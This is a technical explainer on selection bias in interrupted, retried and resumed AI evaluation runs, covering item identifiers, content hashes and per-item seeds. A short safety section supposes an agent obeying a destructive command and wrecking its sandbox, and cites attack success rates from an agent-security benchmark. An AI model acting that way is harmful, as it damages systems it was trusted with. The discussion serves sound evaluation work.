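# Interrupted and Resumed Evaluation Runs as a Source of Selection Bias

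## What happens when a long evaluation stops before it finishes

To evaluate an AI system, testers give it a fixed set of questions or tasks, grade the results, and publish a summary figure, usually the percentage passed. Developers, governments and outside researchers rely on these figures to compare systems and to judge whether a system is safe to release. When language models only answered questions, a test consisted of a prompt, a reply and some grading logic. Many current tests give the model tools and a computer and let it work for hours on a single task, and a full test may contain hundreds of tasks.

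Long evaluations often stop partway. The testers then restart them, repeat part of the work, or publish what they have, and readers can't tell from the published percentage which they did. An interruption can change which results are counted. If the results that are dropped or rerun differ systematically from the rest, the percentage is biased upward or downward. This is a form of *selection bias*, in which the chance that an outcome is counted depends on the outcome itself.

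### From test question to score

An *item* is one test question or task, and an *attempt* is one try at it by the system being tested. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls an item a "task" and an attempt a "trial". An item is a "sample" in *Inspect*, a widely used open-source evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Every Inspect evaluation has a dataset of items, a solver that produces an answer to each, and a scorer that grades the answer.

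One item in Inspect's tutorial asks how to store passwords securely for a login database. The dataset's target answer is strong hashing with salt. The *harness* is the software that presents items, calls the model, and records and scores the results. It adds an instruction to answer briefly, as a security expert would, then sends the prompt to the model over the network and waits. The reply is free text, which a simple text match can't grade, so the harness makes a second call to have a model grade the reply against the target. It then writes the question, reply, target, grade and any error to a log file.

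Even this short item needs two successful calls to a model. An item for an *agent*, a model that acts through tools, needs far more. In the same tutorial, a model searches an isolated Linux machine, called a *sandbox*, for a hidden string. Each command it runs requires another model call and another sandbox operation, and any of them can fail.

The score is the number of successful attempts divided by the number of attempts that count. Because a model may pass an item once and fail it the next time, testers often plan several runs through the items, which Inspect calls *epochs*, and average each item's results before computing the overall score. A wrong answer always counts as an attempt, but it is not obvious whether an attempt that broke off before it could be graded should count.

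### Why runs stop

Most testers reach the model through a provider's API, an interface for programs, and providers limit how many requests a customer may send per minute. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, names bugs and instabilities at providers as the biggest source of evaluation errors, particularly for newly released models. Epoch ran several open models through different providers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. It encountered requests rejected for exceeding the rate limit, empty or truncated replies, and replies that took longer than a ten-minute timeout.

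A harness normally retries a refused request automatically, with increasingly long waits between attempts. The evaluation organisation METR runs the Inspect harness on a cluster of machines, and its *Debugging Stuck Evaluations* includes an error message from the 45th of 50 retries, with waits of 1,800 seconds. Forty-five waits of that length come to more than 22 hours without progress. Inspect retries indefinitely by default, according to METR's *Eval Set Config Reference*, so a run can display "Running" while the provider refuses every request. But a high retry count does not by itself show that a run is stuck. METR also gives an example of a task that completed all its steps after 5,710 retries.

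Running out of memory is another common cause. If this happens to the process that drives the whole evaluation, the operating system kills it and every item in progress stops. A single sandbox that dies interrupts only its own item, which Inspect then restarts. METR's *Runbook* for overloaded runs advises operators to stop and resume a failing process rather than leave it running for hours until memory runs out. Other runs hang on a tool call that never returns, or end when someone presses Ctrl+C.

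These events are frequent enough to affect published results. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work at a command line. They set aside roughly 27 percent of attempts as infrastructure errors when analyzing how attempts ended. Epoch reports that infrastructure difficulties led OpenAI to run only 477 of the 500 problems in the coding test SWE-bench Verified when it evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models.

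How a run stops determines which results remain in its log. The UK AI Security Institute's *Handling Errors* distinguishes errors that the harness handles from sudden crashes. After a handled error, such as an unreliable API or a failed sandbox, the program shuts down cleanly and leaves a log with the status "error" that contains every finished item. Stopping the run with Ctrl+C also leaves a log. After a crash, caused for instance by a power failure or a forced kill, the log's status is still "started" because the program never wrote a final one. The log also lacks any finished items that the harness had not yet written to it, although Inspect can often recover these from a separate buffer.

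The size of that loss depends partly on how many items run at once, because Inspect writes finished items to the log less often when more run in parallel. The UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files* gives the extreme case of a 100-item dataset run with 100 simultaneous connections, where an interruption may leave very few items to recover.

### Resuming, retrying, rerunning and resampling

*Resuming* a run means continuing it from where it stopped and keeping the results already finished. The software company Comet offers a function for this, which its *Resume an interrupted evaluation* describes as replaying only what did not finish. The final score then combines two *segments*, one from before the interruption and one from after.

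A *retry* is a new attempt at an item, made because the earlier attempt ended in an error. In a *partial rerun*, the testers run a subset of items again and replace or supplement the old results. They may choose the subset for any reason, including the items' scores. *Resampling* means drawing a new answer, or a new set of items, when one already exists, whether or not anything went wrong.

Software command names don't always match these definitions. Inspect's `eval-retry` command resumes a run, while its `retry_on_error` setting retries an item. Both differ from repeating a refused request within an attempt. Repeating a refused request discards nothing, because the request produced no answer, whereas retrying the whole item discards whatever the agent had done before the error.

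### Whose failure it was

Whether a second attempt is fair depends largely on what ended the first. An *infrastructure failure* has a cause outside the system under test, such as a network fault, while an *agent failure* is one that the system itself causes. *SWE-Residual* (2026), a test of coding agents, counts an agent that exhausts its budget as having failed the task, but restarts an attempt from the same initial state if a network, model-service or container fault interrupts it.

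Many cases are harder to sort. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), a paper on the system in which DeepSeek runs its agents, describes an agent that searched the entire file system. The search was an ordinary command, but it touched a special file and triggered a bug that crashed the operating system's kernel. A log might show only that the container had stopped. The agent's command caused the crash, but the crash would not have happened without the kernel bug. *InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents on infrastructure work, holds the agent responsible for any damage it causes once its attempt has begun, so it cannot gain a retry by breaking its own environment.

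*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) describes a similar ambiguity in a small simulation where language models run the companies in a supply chain. In the first round, 22 of the 288 calls to one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, failed, and the software recorded each failure as both a decision to order nothing and a broken rule. After Amar tripled the limit on output length, seven calls still failed. In each, the model had used all 12,000 of its allowed tokens (word fragments) on hidden reasoning and returned no visible answer. One could attribute these failures to the limit or to the model. Amar addressed this by reporting failed calls separately from decisions.

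Testers also disagree about how to handle timeouts. *HippoCamp* (2026), a test of agents that work with personal files, reruns attempts that hit a hard timeout. Buchanan and colleagues count a timeout as the agent's result and grade whatever state the agent left behind. Some failed attempts leave too little evidence to judge. Of 746 failed attempts that *SWE-Marathon* (2026) examined on very long software tasks, 141 had crashed before the agent did anything, and another 79 could not be classified with confidence.

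The classification directly affects the score. Suppose a test has ten items with one attempt each, and the run stops with six passes, two failures and two items unfinished.

| Rule for the two unfinished items | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 6 of 8 | 75% |
| Count them as failures | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| Run them again (here one passes and one fails) | 7 of 10 | 70% |

All three calculations are correct, but they measure different things. Counting two items as failures understates the system's performance if a random network fault stopped them, while leaving them out overstates it if the agent crashed its own sandbox on both. The choice also depends on the purpose of the test. Epoch counted API errors as failures when it compared providers, because provider faults were part of what it wanted to measure. It clears such errors before reporting scores on its public benchmarking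 hub, except in pathological cases.

### Bias and noise

Scores also vary when nothing has gone wrong. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified from three models and two agent programs. The score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which single run they picked. This variation is noise with no consistent direction, and averaging over more runs reduces it.

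Losing results at random adds to the noise and does nothing else. Take a system that passes half of its attempts, and plan 1,000 of them. The standard error, the typical size of the random deviation, is about 1.6 percentage points. If a fault wipes out 200 attempts without regard to how they went, the expected score is still 50 percent and the standard error rises to about 1.8 points. (The calculation assumes independent attempts. Anthropic warns that a shared shortage, such as limited memory, can make several attempts fail together, in which case the true uncertainty is larger.)

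The picture changes if failing attempts are likelier to disappear than passing ones. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt passes, *a* the chance that a passing attempt counts, and *b* the chance that a failing attempt counts. Over a large run the score settles at

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

When passes and failures are equally likely to be counted (*a* = *b*), *a* and *b* cancel and the score is *p*, however many attempts are missing. If the score includes every pass but only 80 percent of failures, a system with *p* = 0.5 scores 0.5 / 0.9, or about 56 percent. Using ten times as many items would reduce the noise but not this error.

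Such a dependence can arise even if nobody looks at the answers. Long attempts are the most likely to be in progress when a process crashes, and they tend to fail. Buchanan and colleagues found that timeouts made up more than half of all failed attempts on the repaired Terminal-Bench, and that only 11.8 percent of the timed-out attempts they graded had passed. On a test of this kind, a score computed only from the attempts that finished before a crash will therefore tend to be too high. Retries can have the same effect. The UK AI Security Institute warns in *Handling Errors* that if a bug in the agent appears only on certain kinds of input, retrying on error gives those inputs extra attempts and so a higher chance of success.

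The error can also lower an agent's score. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined a public ranking of agents on airline customer service. The grader ran only when a conversation ended in a recognised way. One general-purpose agent often ended its conversations differently, so the grader had scored only 51 percent of them, and the ranking recorded the rest as failures. Grading the ungraded conversations under the benchmark's rule raised the agent's pass rate from 30 to 43 percent and closed a 13-point gap with an agent program built for that benchmark. Repeating the evaluation with the same software would have reproduced the gap.

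### Which direction of error matters for safety

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* makes the general point that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, which are a developer's arguments that a system is safe enough to use. A flaw can exaggerate or hide a risk, depending on what a pass means.

Suppose the ten items in the table are hacking challenges, and the developer has promised extra safeguards for any system that scores 70 percent or more. Leaving out the unfinished items gives 75 percent and triggers the safeguards, while counting them as failures gives 60 percent and does not. Because a high score is the alarming result here, giving unfinished items zero credit is the lenient choice. If the system would have solved both challenges on a working network, it would have scored 80 percent, so the 60 percent score understates its capability.

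If the items are harmful instructions and the system passes by refusing to carry them out, the same 75 percent makes the system look safer than 60 percent would. But if the two unfinished attempts stopped because the agent obeyed a destructive command and wrecked its sandbox, dropping them as infrastructure failures removes the behaviour the test was meant to find.

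## Identifying each item so that a restart can match it

When a run resumes, the harness loads the planned items again, opens the earlier log and looks up each item by a key. If the log holds a finished result under that key, the harness keeps the result and skips the item. Otherwise it runs the item. On a test with several attempts per item, the key must also include the epoch number.

The lookup can go wrong in two ways. A *false match* attaches an old result to the wrong item, which then never runs. The wrong result goes into the score, usually without any error message. A *missed match* reruns a finished item. This costs money and replaces one random outcome with another, but the new result at least belongs to the right item.

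How often either happens depends on what the key contains. The key can be the item's position in the dataset, an explicit identifier, or a *content hash*, which is a short fingerprint computed from the item's content.

### Position in the dataset

The simplest key is the row number. When a dataset has no identifiers of its own, Inspect numbers the items from 1, according to UK AISI's *Datasets*. Row numbers work as long as every segment reads the same rows in the same order. If someone inserts a row at the top of the file, every later item moves down by one, and a restart pairs each old result with a neighbouring item.

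UK AISI's *Eval Sets*, the guide to running several Inspect evaluations together, explains that Inspect needs a stable, unique identifier for each item before it can reuse finished results, and that automatic numbering does not work correctly on shuffled data. If Inspect detects a call to its own `dataset.shuffle()` method, it logs a warning and reuses nothing, so at worst some work is repeated. It does not detect shuffling done by other means, such as a custom reader that shuffles a Python list before passing it to Inspect, or a database query that returns rows in no fixed order. The guide advises anyone who wants both shuffling and reuse to give each item an explicit `id` field.

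Until August 2026, Inspect's own `hf_dataset` function, which loads datasets from the hosting site Hugging Face, had a fault of this kind. When users turned on both automatic numbering and shuffling, it numbered records by their shuffled positions. An unseeded shuffle therefore gave a record a new number each time, which "silently corrupted" retries, according to UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026). The corrected version ties each number to its record. The fix changed the numbers of affected datasets once, so the changelog warns users not to use the new version to retry an evaluation set left unfinished under the old one.

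### A reshuffled restart with 200 items

A hypothetical test has 200 items with one attempt each. The system passes 70 percent of the 120 quick items and 20 percent of the 80 slow ones. A complete run would produce 84 + 16 = 100 passes on average, so the true score is 50 percent.

The run stops after the quick items finish but before the slow ones do. The log holds 120 results, each filed under its item's position. On restart, the harness shuffles the data again and matches by position. It skips the 120 positions that already have a result and runs whatever items now occupy the other 80.

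Those 80 positions hold a random draw from all 200 items. Since 60 percent of the dataset is quick, they contain on average 48 quick items and 32 slow ones. The harness scores those 48 quick items a second time. It never runs the other 48 slow items, because they are now in positions it has recorded as finished.

| | Quick results | Slow results | Expected passes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart that matches correctly | 120 | 80 | 84 + 16 = 100 | 50% |
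| Restart that reshuffles | 168 | 32 | 117.6 + 6.4 = 124 | 62% |
| No restart, unfinished items left out | 120 | 0 | 84 | 70% |

In the reshuffled run, 48 prompts occur twice. The log still looks complete because its 200 results are numbered 1 to 200, with no number missing or repeated. Only comparing the prompts themselves would reveal the duplicates.

The size of the error follows from a short formula. Let *f* be the share of items finished before the stop, *q* their success rate, and *r* the success rate of the rest. The remaining positions should have a success rate of *r*, but after the reshuffle they have the average rate of the whole dataset, *fq* + (1 − *f*)*r*. The score is therefore too high by

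*f*(1 − *f*)(*q* − *r*),

which here is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.12, or 12 points. The error is largest when the run stops halfway, and it disappears if finished and unfinished items are equally hard. A lucky shuffle would not rescue the run in the example. About 95 percent of shuffles repeat between 41 and 55 quick items, which puts the expected score between 60 and 64 percent.

### Explicit identifiers

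An explicit identifier stays with an item even if the item's position changes. Many datasets already include one. UK AISI's instructions for loading HumanEval, a set of programming problems, map the dataset's own `task_id` column to Inspect's `id` field. With such identifiers, the restart in the example would identify exactly the 80 slow items as unfinished, whatever their order, and the score would average 50 percent.

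Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations*, written for a shared collection of Inspect evaluations, tells developers to use a dataset's existing identifiers. If there are none, developers should generate consistent and predictable ones, so that a user can pick out an item by its identifier even in shuffled data. The guidance suggests combining a category name with an index, as in `biology_12`. This is easier to read than a bare number, but the index is still a position within the category, so inserting a biology question would renumber those after it. The guidance also recommends pinning the dataset to one commit, a fixed version in its revision history, which prevents this renumbering. Even plain row numbers are then stable, provided that the harness assigns them before any shuffling.

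Stable identifiers also make it possible to add items to a dataset without rerunning the earlier ones. Since version 0.3.270, released in September 2026, Inspect keeps the old results and runs only the new items, provided that the identifiers are stable and every earlier item is still in the dataset. Otherwise, it reruns the whole dataset.

Even explicit identifiers can be matched incorrectly because of their format. Until a September 2026 release, looking up item 1 in one of Inspect's log formats could also return an item named "001". Inspect now compares the exact text. The same release changed how Inspect names the folders for *checkpoints*, which are saved states from which a half-finished item can continue. Items whose identifiers contain a slash or certain other characters, or are longer than 200 bytes, can no longer resume from checkpoints saved by earlier versions.

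Each item also needs an identifier separate from any identifier for the attempt. Braintrust, a company that sells evaluation software, recommends deriving a row's identifier from the item's identifier or a hash of its input, so that a restarted worker writes to the same row instead of adding a duplicate. It also recommends labelling every record with an attempt number that changes at each restart. Without this number, records of individual model and tool calls from the interrupted attempt stay under the row, mixed with those from the new attempt, until someone deletes them.

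An explicit identifier does not show whether an item has changed. Suppose 10 of the 120 finished items had a wrong target in the dataset, and the system answered 8 of those correctly but was marked wrong. During the interruption, a maintainer corrects the targets without changing the identifiers. A restart that matches by identifier keeps those 8 correct answers marked wrong, which lowers the score on 200 items by 4 percentage points.

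### Building a content hash

A hash function turns any sequence of bytes into a number of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same result, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. If the key had included the target, correcting the 10 targets would have changed those items' keys, and the harness would have run them again.

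The hash should cover every field of the item that can change what the model does or how the scorer grades it.

| Field | What to hash |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The full text, including any standing instructions and the answer options |
| Target | The expected answer or the grading instructions |
| Attached files | The bytes of each file, along with the name the model sees |
| Tool definitions | Each tool's name, description and parameters |
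| Scorer version | A number that changes whenever the grading rule changes |

For an agent, the list should also include the setup script and the sandbox image. It should leave out row numbers, timestamps and local file paths, because these can differ between segments even when the item is the same. Google's *Practical Considerations*, a guide to preparing machine-learning data, likewise gives the general advice that the inputs to a hash should not change from run to run.

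Attached files need particular care because an Inspect item can specify a file by its path or web address, and a hash of the path stays the same when someone replaces the file. The evaluation software described in pkg.go.dev's *cache* (2026) avoids this problem by including hashes of the attached files in its key, along with the test case, the graders and the model's name. Hashing also works for large files, which the experiment-running tool Ramble reads in blocks of one mebibyte, updating the hash as it goes.

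The scorer version matters because an upgrade can change the grade of an unchanged answer. Until August 2026, Inspect's `exact()` scorer ignored word order and counted "world hello" as an exact match for "hello world". If a run started before that upgrade and resumed after it, its two segments would have been graded by different rules. Inspect Evals keeps a coarser record, a single comparability version for each evaluation. Its *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* shows this number rising from 3 to 4 for the machine-learning test MLE-Bench in a February 2026 release that included a longer time limit. A developer could include such a number in every item's hash, but every change to it would then invalidate all the finished results.

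Next, the harness has to write the chosen fields in a *canonical form*, so that equal content always yields equal bytes. JSON, the usual text format for structured data, allows the same record to list its fields in any order and with any spacing. HashDist, a tool for managing software builds, sorts the field names, removes optional spacing, puts the document's type in front and applies SHA-256. It also has a check that rejects documents containing floating-point numbers, since one value can have several spellings, such as 0 and 0.0. An item treated this way might look as follows:

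```
item|{"files":{"access.log":"<SHA-256 of the file>"},"prompt":"Which user deleted the backup?","scorer":"exact-2","target":"mallory","tools":["<SHA-256 of the bash tool's definition>"]}
```

Only the field names should be sorted. The order of answer options is part of the question, so the hash should depend on it. If the harness shuffles the options, Inspect rewrites the target to match, and a hash computed after the shuffle would change whenever a restart used a new order. Computing the hash before the shuffle avoids this, and the log can record the shuffled order separately.

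Python's built-in `hash()` is unsuitable for making these keys. Grilly's *Stable Hashing and Ingestion Checkpoints*, the notes of a small software project, points out that its results vary at random from one process to the next. A restart is a new process, so none of the old keys would match.

Two items with the same content have the same hash. If 5 of a dataset's 200 rows are exact copies of earlier rows, a harness that looks up only the hash will skip each copy once the matching row is done, and the run will produce 195 results. The solution is to number the occurrences and use the hash plus "copy 1" or "copy 2" as the key. The numbers can be assigned in any order because the rows are interchangeable. Whether the dataset should contain duplicates is a separate question that should not be decided during a restart.

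Many tools display shortened hashes because all 64 characters are awkward to read. Shortening increases the risk that two different items share a key, in which case one of them never runs. Among *n* items with *b*-bit hashes, the expected number of clashing pairs is about *n*²/(2 × 2^*b*). For 10,000 items, the risk of a clash is roughly 1.2 percent with eight characters (32 bits) and about one in six million with twelve (48 bits). With only four characters, even 200 items have a 26 percent chance of at least one clash. *ID Strategy*, a design note for another small project, displays twelve characters and stores the full hash to detect collisions, which adds almost no overhead.

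If a harness matches items by a strict hash of their text, deleting a trailing space makes an item look new. Hashing the exact text is still safer than removing surplus whitespace first, because the error it causes is a missed match, whereas indentation is part of the meaning of a Python program and even a stray space can alter how a model processes a prompt. Missed matches can bias the score, however, if a maintainer tidies only the prompts of 20 failed items, so that only those failures get a second attempt. At a success rate of one half, they would yield 10 new passes and add 5 points to a 200-item score. To guard against this, a harness can also store a hash of the text with whitespace normalised. When only the strict hash has changed, a person can decide whether the old result stands, preferably without seeing it.

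### Hashing the item or hashing the request

Some tools hash the request they send to the model, rather than the item itself. NVIDIA documents this method for its NeMo Evaluator software, where the key is the SHA-256 hash of the whole request, written as JSON with sorted field names. The documentation's example request contains the messages, the temperature (which controls how random the answers are) and a limit on output length.

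A request hash identifies a call to the model, while an item hash identifies a question together with its grading. They respond to different changes:

| Between two segments | Item hash | Request hash |
|---|---|---|
| A tester raises the temperature | Same | Different |
| A maintainer corrects the target | Different | Same |
| A harness upgrade assembles the prompt differently | Same | Different |
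| The same item comes up in a second epoch | Same | Same |

Upgrades can change the prompt. Before October 2026, several of Inspect's prompt-building functions moved text after the images in a message even when the developer had put it first. Inspect now keeps the developer's order, and baseline scores may shift as a result, according to the changelog. The model now receives a different prompt in these tests, but the items haven't changed, so their hashes would stay the same.

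Request hashes have a further limit with agents. One item may involve hundreds of requests, each containing all earlier replies and tool output, so a new timestamp in a directory listing changes the hash of every later request. Request hashes can therefore help the harness avoid repeating calls, but they can't show whether an agent has finished an item. For that, the harness needs an item key and a single check of settings such as temperature for the whole run.

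### The lmms-eval cache key

The documented key for lmms-eval, a harness for models that process images as well as text, falls between these two designs. The harness can store answers that a model produced without random sampling and reuse them in later runs. lmms-eval's *Response Cache* describes the key as a SHA-256 hash of eight fields. The right-hand column below shows what would happen to each field if someone rewrote the question in row 57 but kept its number.

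| Field | Meaning | After the edit to row 57 |
|---|---|---|
| `v` | Version of the cache format | Unchanged |
| `rt` | Request type: generate text, or rate the probability of a given text | Unchanged |
| `tn` | Task name | Unchanged |
| `did` | Item number in the dataset | Unchanged (57) |
| `idx` | Which answer option the request concerns | Unchanged |
| `gk` | Generation settings, such as temperature and length limit | Unchanged |
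| `ch` | A content hash, for probability requests only | Unclear |
| `tf` | Hash of the task's configuration file | Unchanged, unless the file changes too |

For generated answers, the key would therefore stay the same, and lmms-eval would return the answer to the old question. This is inferred from the documentation, not tested by running the software. The outcome for probability requests is less clear, because the name `ch` suggests a hash of the text, but the documentation describes its purpose only as separating conditional from unconditional requests. If the configuration file names the dataset's version, updating that version avoids the problem, because it changes `tf` and so invalidates every stored answer for the task.

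The description of `tf` also leaves unclear what the hash covers. One passage defines `tf` as a hash of the configuration file, but according to another, editing the prompt function also changes it. If the function is in a separate Python file that the configuration only names, editing the function would not change a hash of the configuration alone.

Because lmms-eval stores answers and grades them afresh, a false match would make it grade an old answer against another question's target. In the 200-item example, each old result instead kept the grade it had earned on its own question. Suppose the 200 items are multiple-choice questions with four options, and the item number is the shuffled position. About a quarter of the 120 stored answers would then be right by chance, and half of the 80 new answers would be right. That makes 30 + 40 = 70 passes, or 35 percent, compared with 62 percent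 for the same mistake with stored grades.

According to lmms-eval's *Caching and reloading responses*, the key in an earlier version of the cache consisted of only the task name and the item number, with separate folders for different models. A tester could rewrite the prompt template or raise the length limit and still receive the old answers. The newer eight-field key covers the length limit and the task configuration. Neither key has a documented field for the text of the dataset row, so the older guide's advice to keep item numbers stable across runs still applies.

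### Using identifiers and hashes together

EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, or lm-eval, already computes most of what a stricter check would need. By default, it logs a number and three hashes for each item: `doc_hash` for the entire dataset row, `prompt_hash` for the prompt as sent, and `target_hash` for the expected answer. If only `doc_hash` and `target_hash` differ between segments, the model saw the same prompt, so the tester can regrade the old answer without calling the model again.

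Within a run, however, lm-eval groups results by item number, and the code that writes the hashes does not use them for matching. The hashes are useful for comparing logs afterwards. In the 200-item example, 48 `doc_hash` values would appear twice, under different item numbers.

Any change in whitespace also changes these hashes, because lm-eval's source code applies SHA-256 to the exact text. The code writes out the row without sorting its field names, so if a new release of a dataset stored the same columns in a different order, every `doc_hash` would change even though the questions had not.

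A harness that keeps both an explicit identifier and a content hash can distinguish cases that either would confuse on its own:

| Identifier | Content hash | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | The same item | Keep the old result |
| Same | Different | Someone edited the item | Run it again, or regrade if only the target or scorer changed |
| Different | Same | Someone renumbered the dataset, or the item is a duplicate | Keep the old result, but use it for one item only |
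| Different | Different | A new item | Run it |

The harness should apply these rules to passes and failures alike, before anyone looks at the scores. It should also log every item whose identifier and hash disagree, because a large number of them usually means that the dataset changed or the software was upgraded. In that case, restarting the run from the beginning may be simpler than repairing it.

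## Handling seeds and random order across a restart

A restart can change the test even if it matches every old result to the right item, because harnesses make random choices. They may draw a subset of the dataset or shuffle the answer options, and a new process may do either differently. Programs make such choices with a *pseudo-random generator*, a formula that produces an irregular-looking sequence of numbers. The *seed* is the number that starts the sequence, and the same seed always gives the same sequence.

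### What a seed may control

Harnesses differ in how much a setting called "seed" covers. It may control any of these choices:

| Random choice | What goes wrong if it changes partway |
|---|---|
| Which items the run draws from a larger dataset | The two segments test different subsets, and some planned items never run |
| The order of the items | Results attach to the wrong items if the harness matches by position; otherwise little |
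| The worked examples in the prompt | Later items come with better or worse help than earlier ones |
| The order of the answer options | The correct answer moves, which matters if the model favours the first option, and a stored "B" may refer to a different answer |
| The sampling of tokens | Unfinished items get new draws, so nobody can reproduce the run exactly |
| The simulated environment | An agent faces a different task, or continues from a saved state that no longer fits its surroundings |

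Suppose new worked examples in the prompt raise the success rate by 5 points, but only the last 80 of 200 items receive them. The overall score would then be 2 points higher than with the old prompt and 3 points lower than with the new one.

Some seeds have no effect. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026), a study of how harness settings affect model rankings, lists seven seeds, one of which determines which items the study evaluates. The seed for generating text doesn't change the output, because the study sets the temperature to 0, at which a model always takes its most probable next token.

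Other random choices have no visible setting. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, examined Agent Security Bench, which gives an agent two harmless tools and one that belongs to an attacker. The benchmark's code collects the tool names in a Python set, which has no fixed order, so the order the agent sees depends on a hash seed that Python draws anew for each process. Changing only this seed changed up to 17 percent of an agent's 400 verdicts, but the attack success rate moved by at most 5 points because most changes cancelled out. Tool order explained the whole effect, since the verdict never differed in the 5,439 comparisons where two seeds produced the same order.

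A resumed run of this benchmark would use different tool orders before and after the stop, even if the tester had fixed every documented seed. If the tester reran only the failed cases, the changes would no longer cancel out.

Sorting the tools makes the order repeatable, but it also affects the result. The attackers' tools in this benchmark have capitalised names, so they sort ahead of the harmless tools, which have lower-case names. For Llama-3.1-8B, Bounite and Iklassov counted 193 successful attacks with sorted tools and 118 with the reverse order.

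### Why one sequential generator fails on resume

Many programs start one random number generator at the beginning of a run and take the next number whenever they need one. A toy generator might multiply the last number by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after division by 16. Starting from seed 7, it produces 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14 and so on. The harness uses one number per item, for instance to order the answer options.

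| Item | No interruption | Restart after item 4 | Item 3 retried once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 8, then 11 |
| 4 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 12 |
| **7** | **12** | **8** | **15** |
| 8 | 15 | 11 | 14 |

Item 7 should receive the seventh number, 12. After the restart, the generator begins again at 6, and item 7 is the third item to receive a number, so it gets 8. Retrying item 3 once also shifts every later item by one place.

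This fault makes items 5 to 8 repeat the draws of items 1 to 4, and the run cannot be reproduced without knowing where it stopped. It does not push the score in a particular direction, because 8 taken alone is as good a random number as 12. It does more harm when the random numbers decide which items the run includes.

One solution is to save the random number generator's internal state and restore it on restart. *Beyond the Parameter Monolith* (2026) notes that the data a resumed training job samples depend on whether the job restores the sampler and generator, so using the same seed does not guarantee the same data. Restoring the state works if a process handles items one at a time. If many items run in parallel, however, the order in which they request random numbers depends on network delays, so even two uninterrupted runs can differ. The program may also crash before it saves the latest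 state.

### A separate seed for each item

A better solution is to give every item its own generator, with a seed computed from facts that a restart does not change:

```
seed = SHA-256(["run-42", "biology_12", 2, "answer order"])
```

The four fields are the run seed, the item's identifier, the epoch and the purpose of the draw. None of them depends on how many draws came earlier, which items have finished or how often the run has stopped, so the harness computes the same seed for `biology_12` whether that item runs first, last or after three restarts. Extra draws within one item don't affect any other item. With this method, all three columns of the table above would agree, provided that a retry reuses its item's seed.

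Writing the fields as a list keeps them separate. If the harness joined them without a separator, item 1 in epoch 12 and item 11 in epoch 2 would both become "112" and share a seed.

*Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) uses this method to order answer options. It hashes the seed 42, the example's ID and the permutation number, then passes the first 16 characters of the hash to a shuffling function.

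The purpose field prevents different random choices from sharing draws. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) derives its seeds from one master seed with NumPy's `SeedSequence`, which can produce a numbered series of "child" seeds. In its printed formulas, the text-generating model in round *r* uses child *r* from a list of 100, and the tool-selecting model uses child *r* from a list of 200. NumPy numbers the children from zero whatever the length of the list, so under these formulas both models get the same seed in every round. The study's code may differ from the formulas, but including a purpose such as "generator" or "selector" in the hash would rule out the problem.

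Testers also have to decide whether a retry should change the seed. If the hash leaves out the retry number, a retry gets the same draws, so a network fault does not give the system another chance with different answer options. Including the number makes sense when a particular draw causes the crash, since the same seed would trigger it again.

Bounite and Iklassov solve their tool-order problem similarly. They hash each tool together with the case and a key chosen by the evaluator, then sort the tools by hash. With this *keyed order*, changing Python's hash seed no longer changed any verdict for any of the seven agents. A single key still gives each case one arbitrary order. For Llama-3.1-8B, the choice of key adds a standard deviation of about 1.3 points to the attack success rate, and averaging over eight keys reduces it to about 0.5.

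### Shuffling before taking a subset

To save money, testers often run only part of a dataset. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), which compares ways of allocating a model's computation, used 150 of the 500 questions in the mathematics test MATH500. A simple way to choose such a subset is to shuffle the dataset and take the first 150 questions. If a restart shuffles differently, the first 150 will be different, and two random selections of 150 questions from 500 share only 45 on average.

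Suppose the 500 items have the same mix as in the earlier example: 60 percent are quick and have a 70 percent success rate, and 40 percent are slow and have a 20 percent success rate. The planned subset contains 90 quick and 60 slow items, and the run stops when all the quick items but none of the slow ones have finished. The restart draws a new subset, which on average contains 27 of the 90 finished items. The harness matches results by identifier, so it keeps those 27 results and runs the other 123 items, 63 quick and 60 slow.

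If the harness scores only the new subset, the expected result is 63 + 12 = 75 passes from 150 items, or 50 percent, which is correct. If it scores everything in the log, it counts 213 results, including all 90 quick items from the first segment, and the expected score rises to about 56 percent. The score rises because the quick items had two chances to enter the sample, even though every result is matched to the right item.

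A fixed seed does not preserve the sample if the dataset changes, because one additional row can rearrange the entire shuffle. A safer method is to hash each item's identifier with the run seed and keep the 150 items with the smallest hashes, so that a new row can displace at most one of them. The simplest protection is to save the list of selected identifiers before the run begins.

Software upgrades can also change which items are selected. According to UK AISI's changelog, Inspect's dataset-loading functions have treated an integer passed as the `shuffle` argument as a seed since version 0.3.277, released on 6 October 2026, so `shuffle=0` now shuffles with seed 0. Before that, `shuffle=0` probably left the items unshuffled and `shuffle=42` probably shuffled them without a fixed seed, because Python treats 0 as false and other integers as true. A run that began with `shuffle=0` before the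 upgrade and resumed after it would switch from file order to a shuffled order. If the run were limited to 150 of 500 items, most of the selected items would change too.

### Extra epochs that reuse a seed

The opposite fault occurs when attempts that should differ receive the same random numbers. If the seed leaves out the epoch and the model is otherwise deterministic, each additional epoch repeats the first.

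If a test has 100 items with five epochs each, and every attempt has an even chance of passing, 500 independent attempts give a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. If four of the five epochs are copies of the first, there are 100 independent attempts and the true standard error is 5 points. The average score is still unbiased, but treating all 500 attempts as independent makes the test look more than twice as precise as it is.

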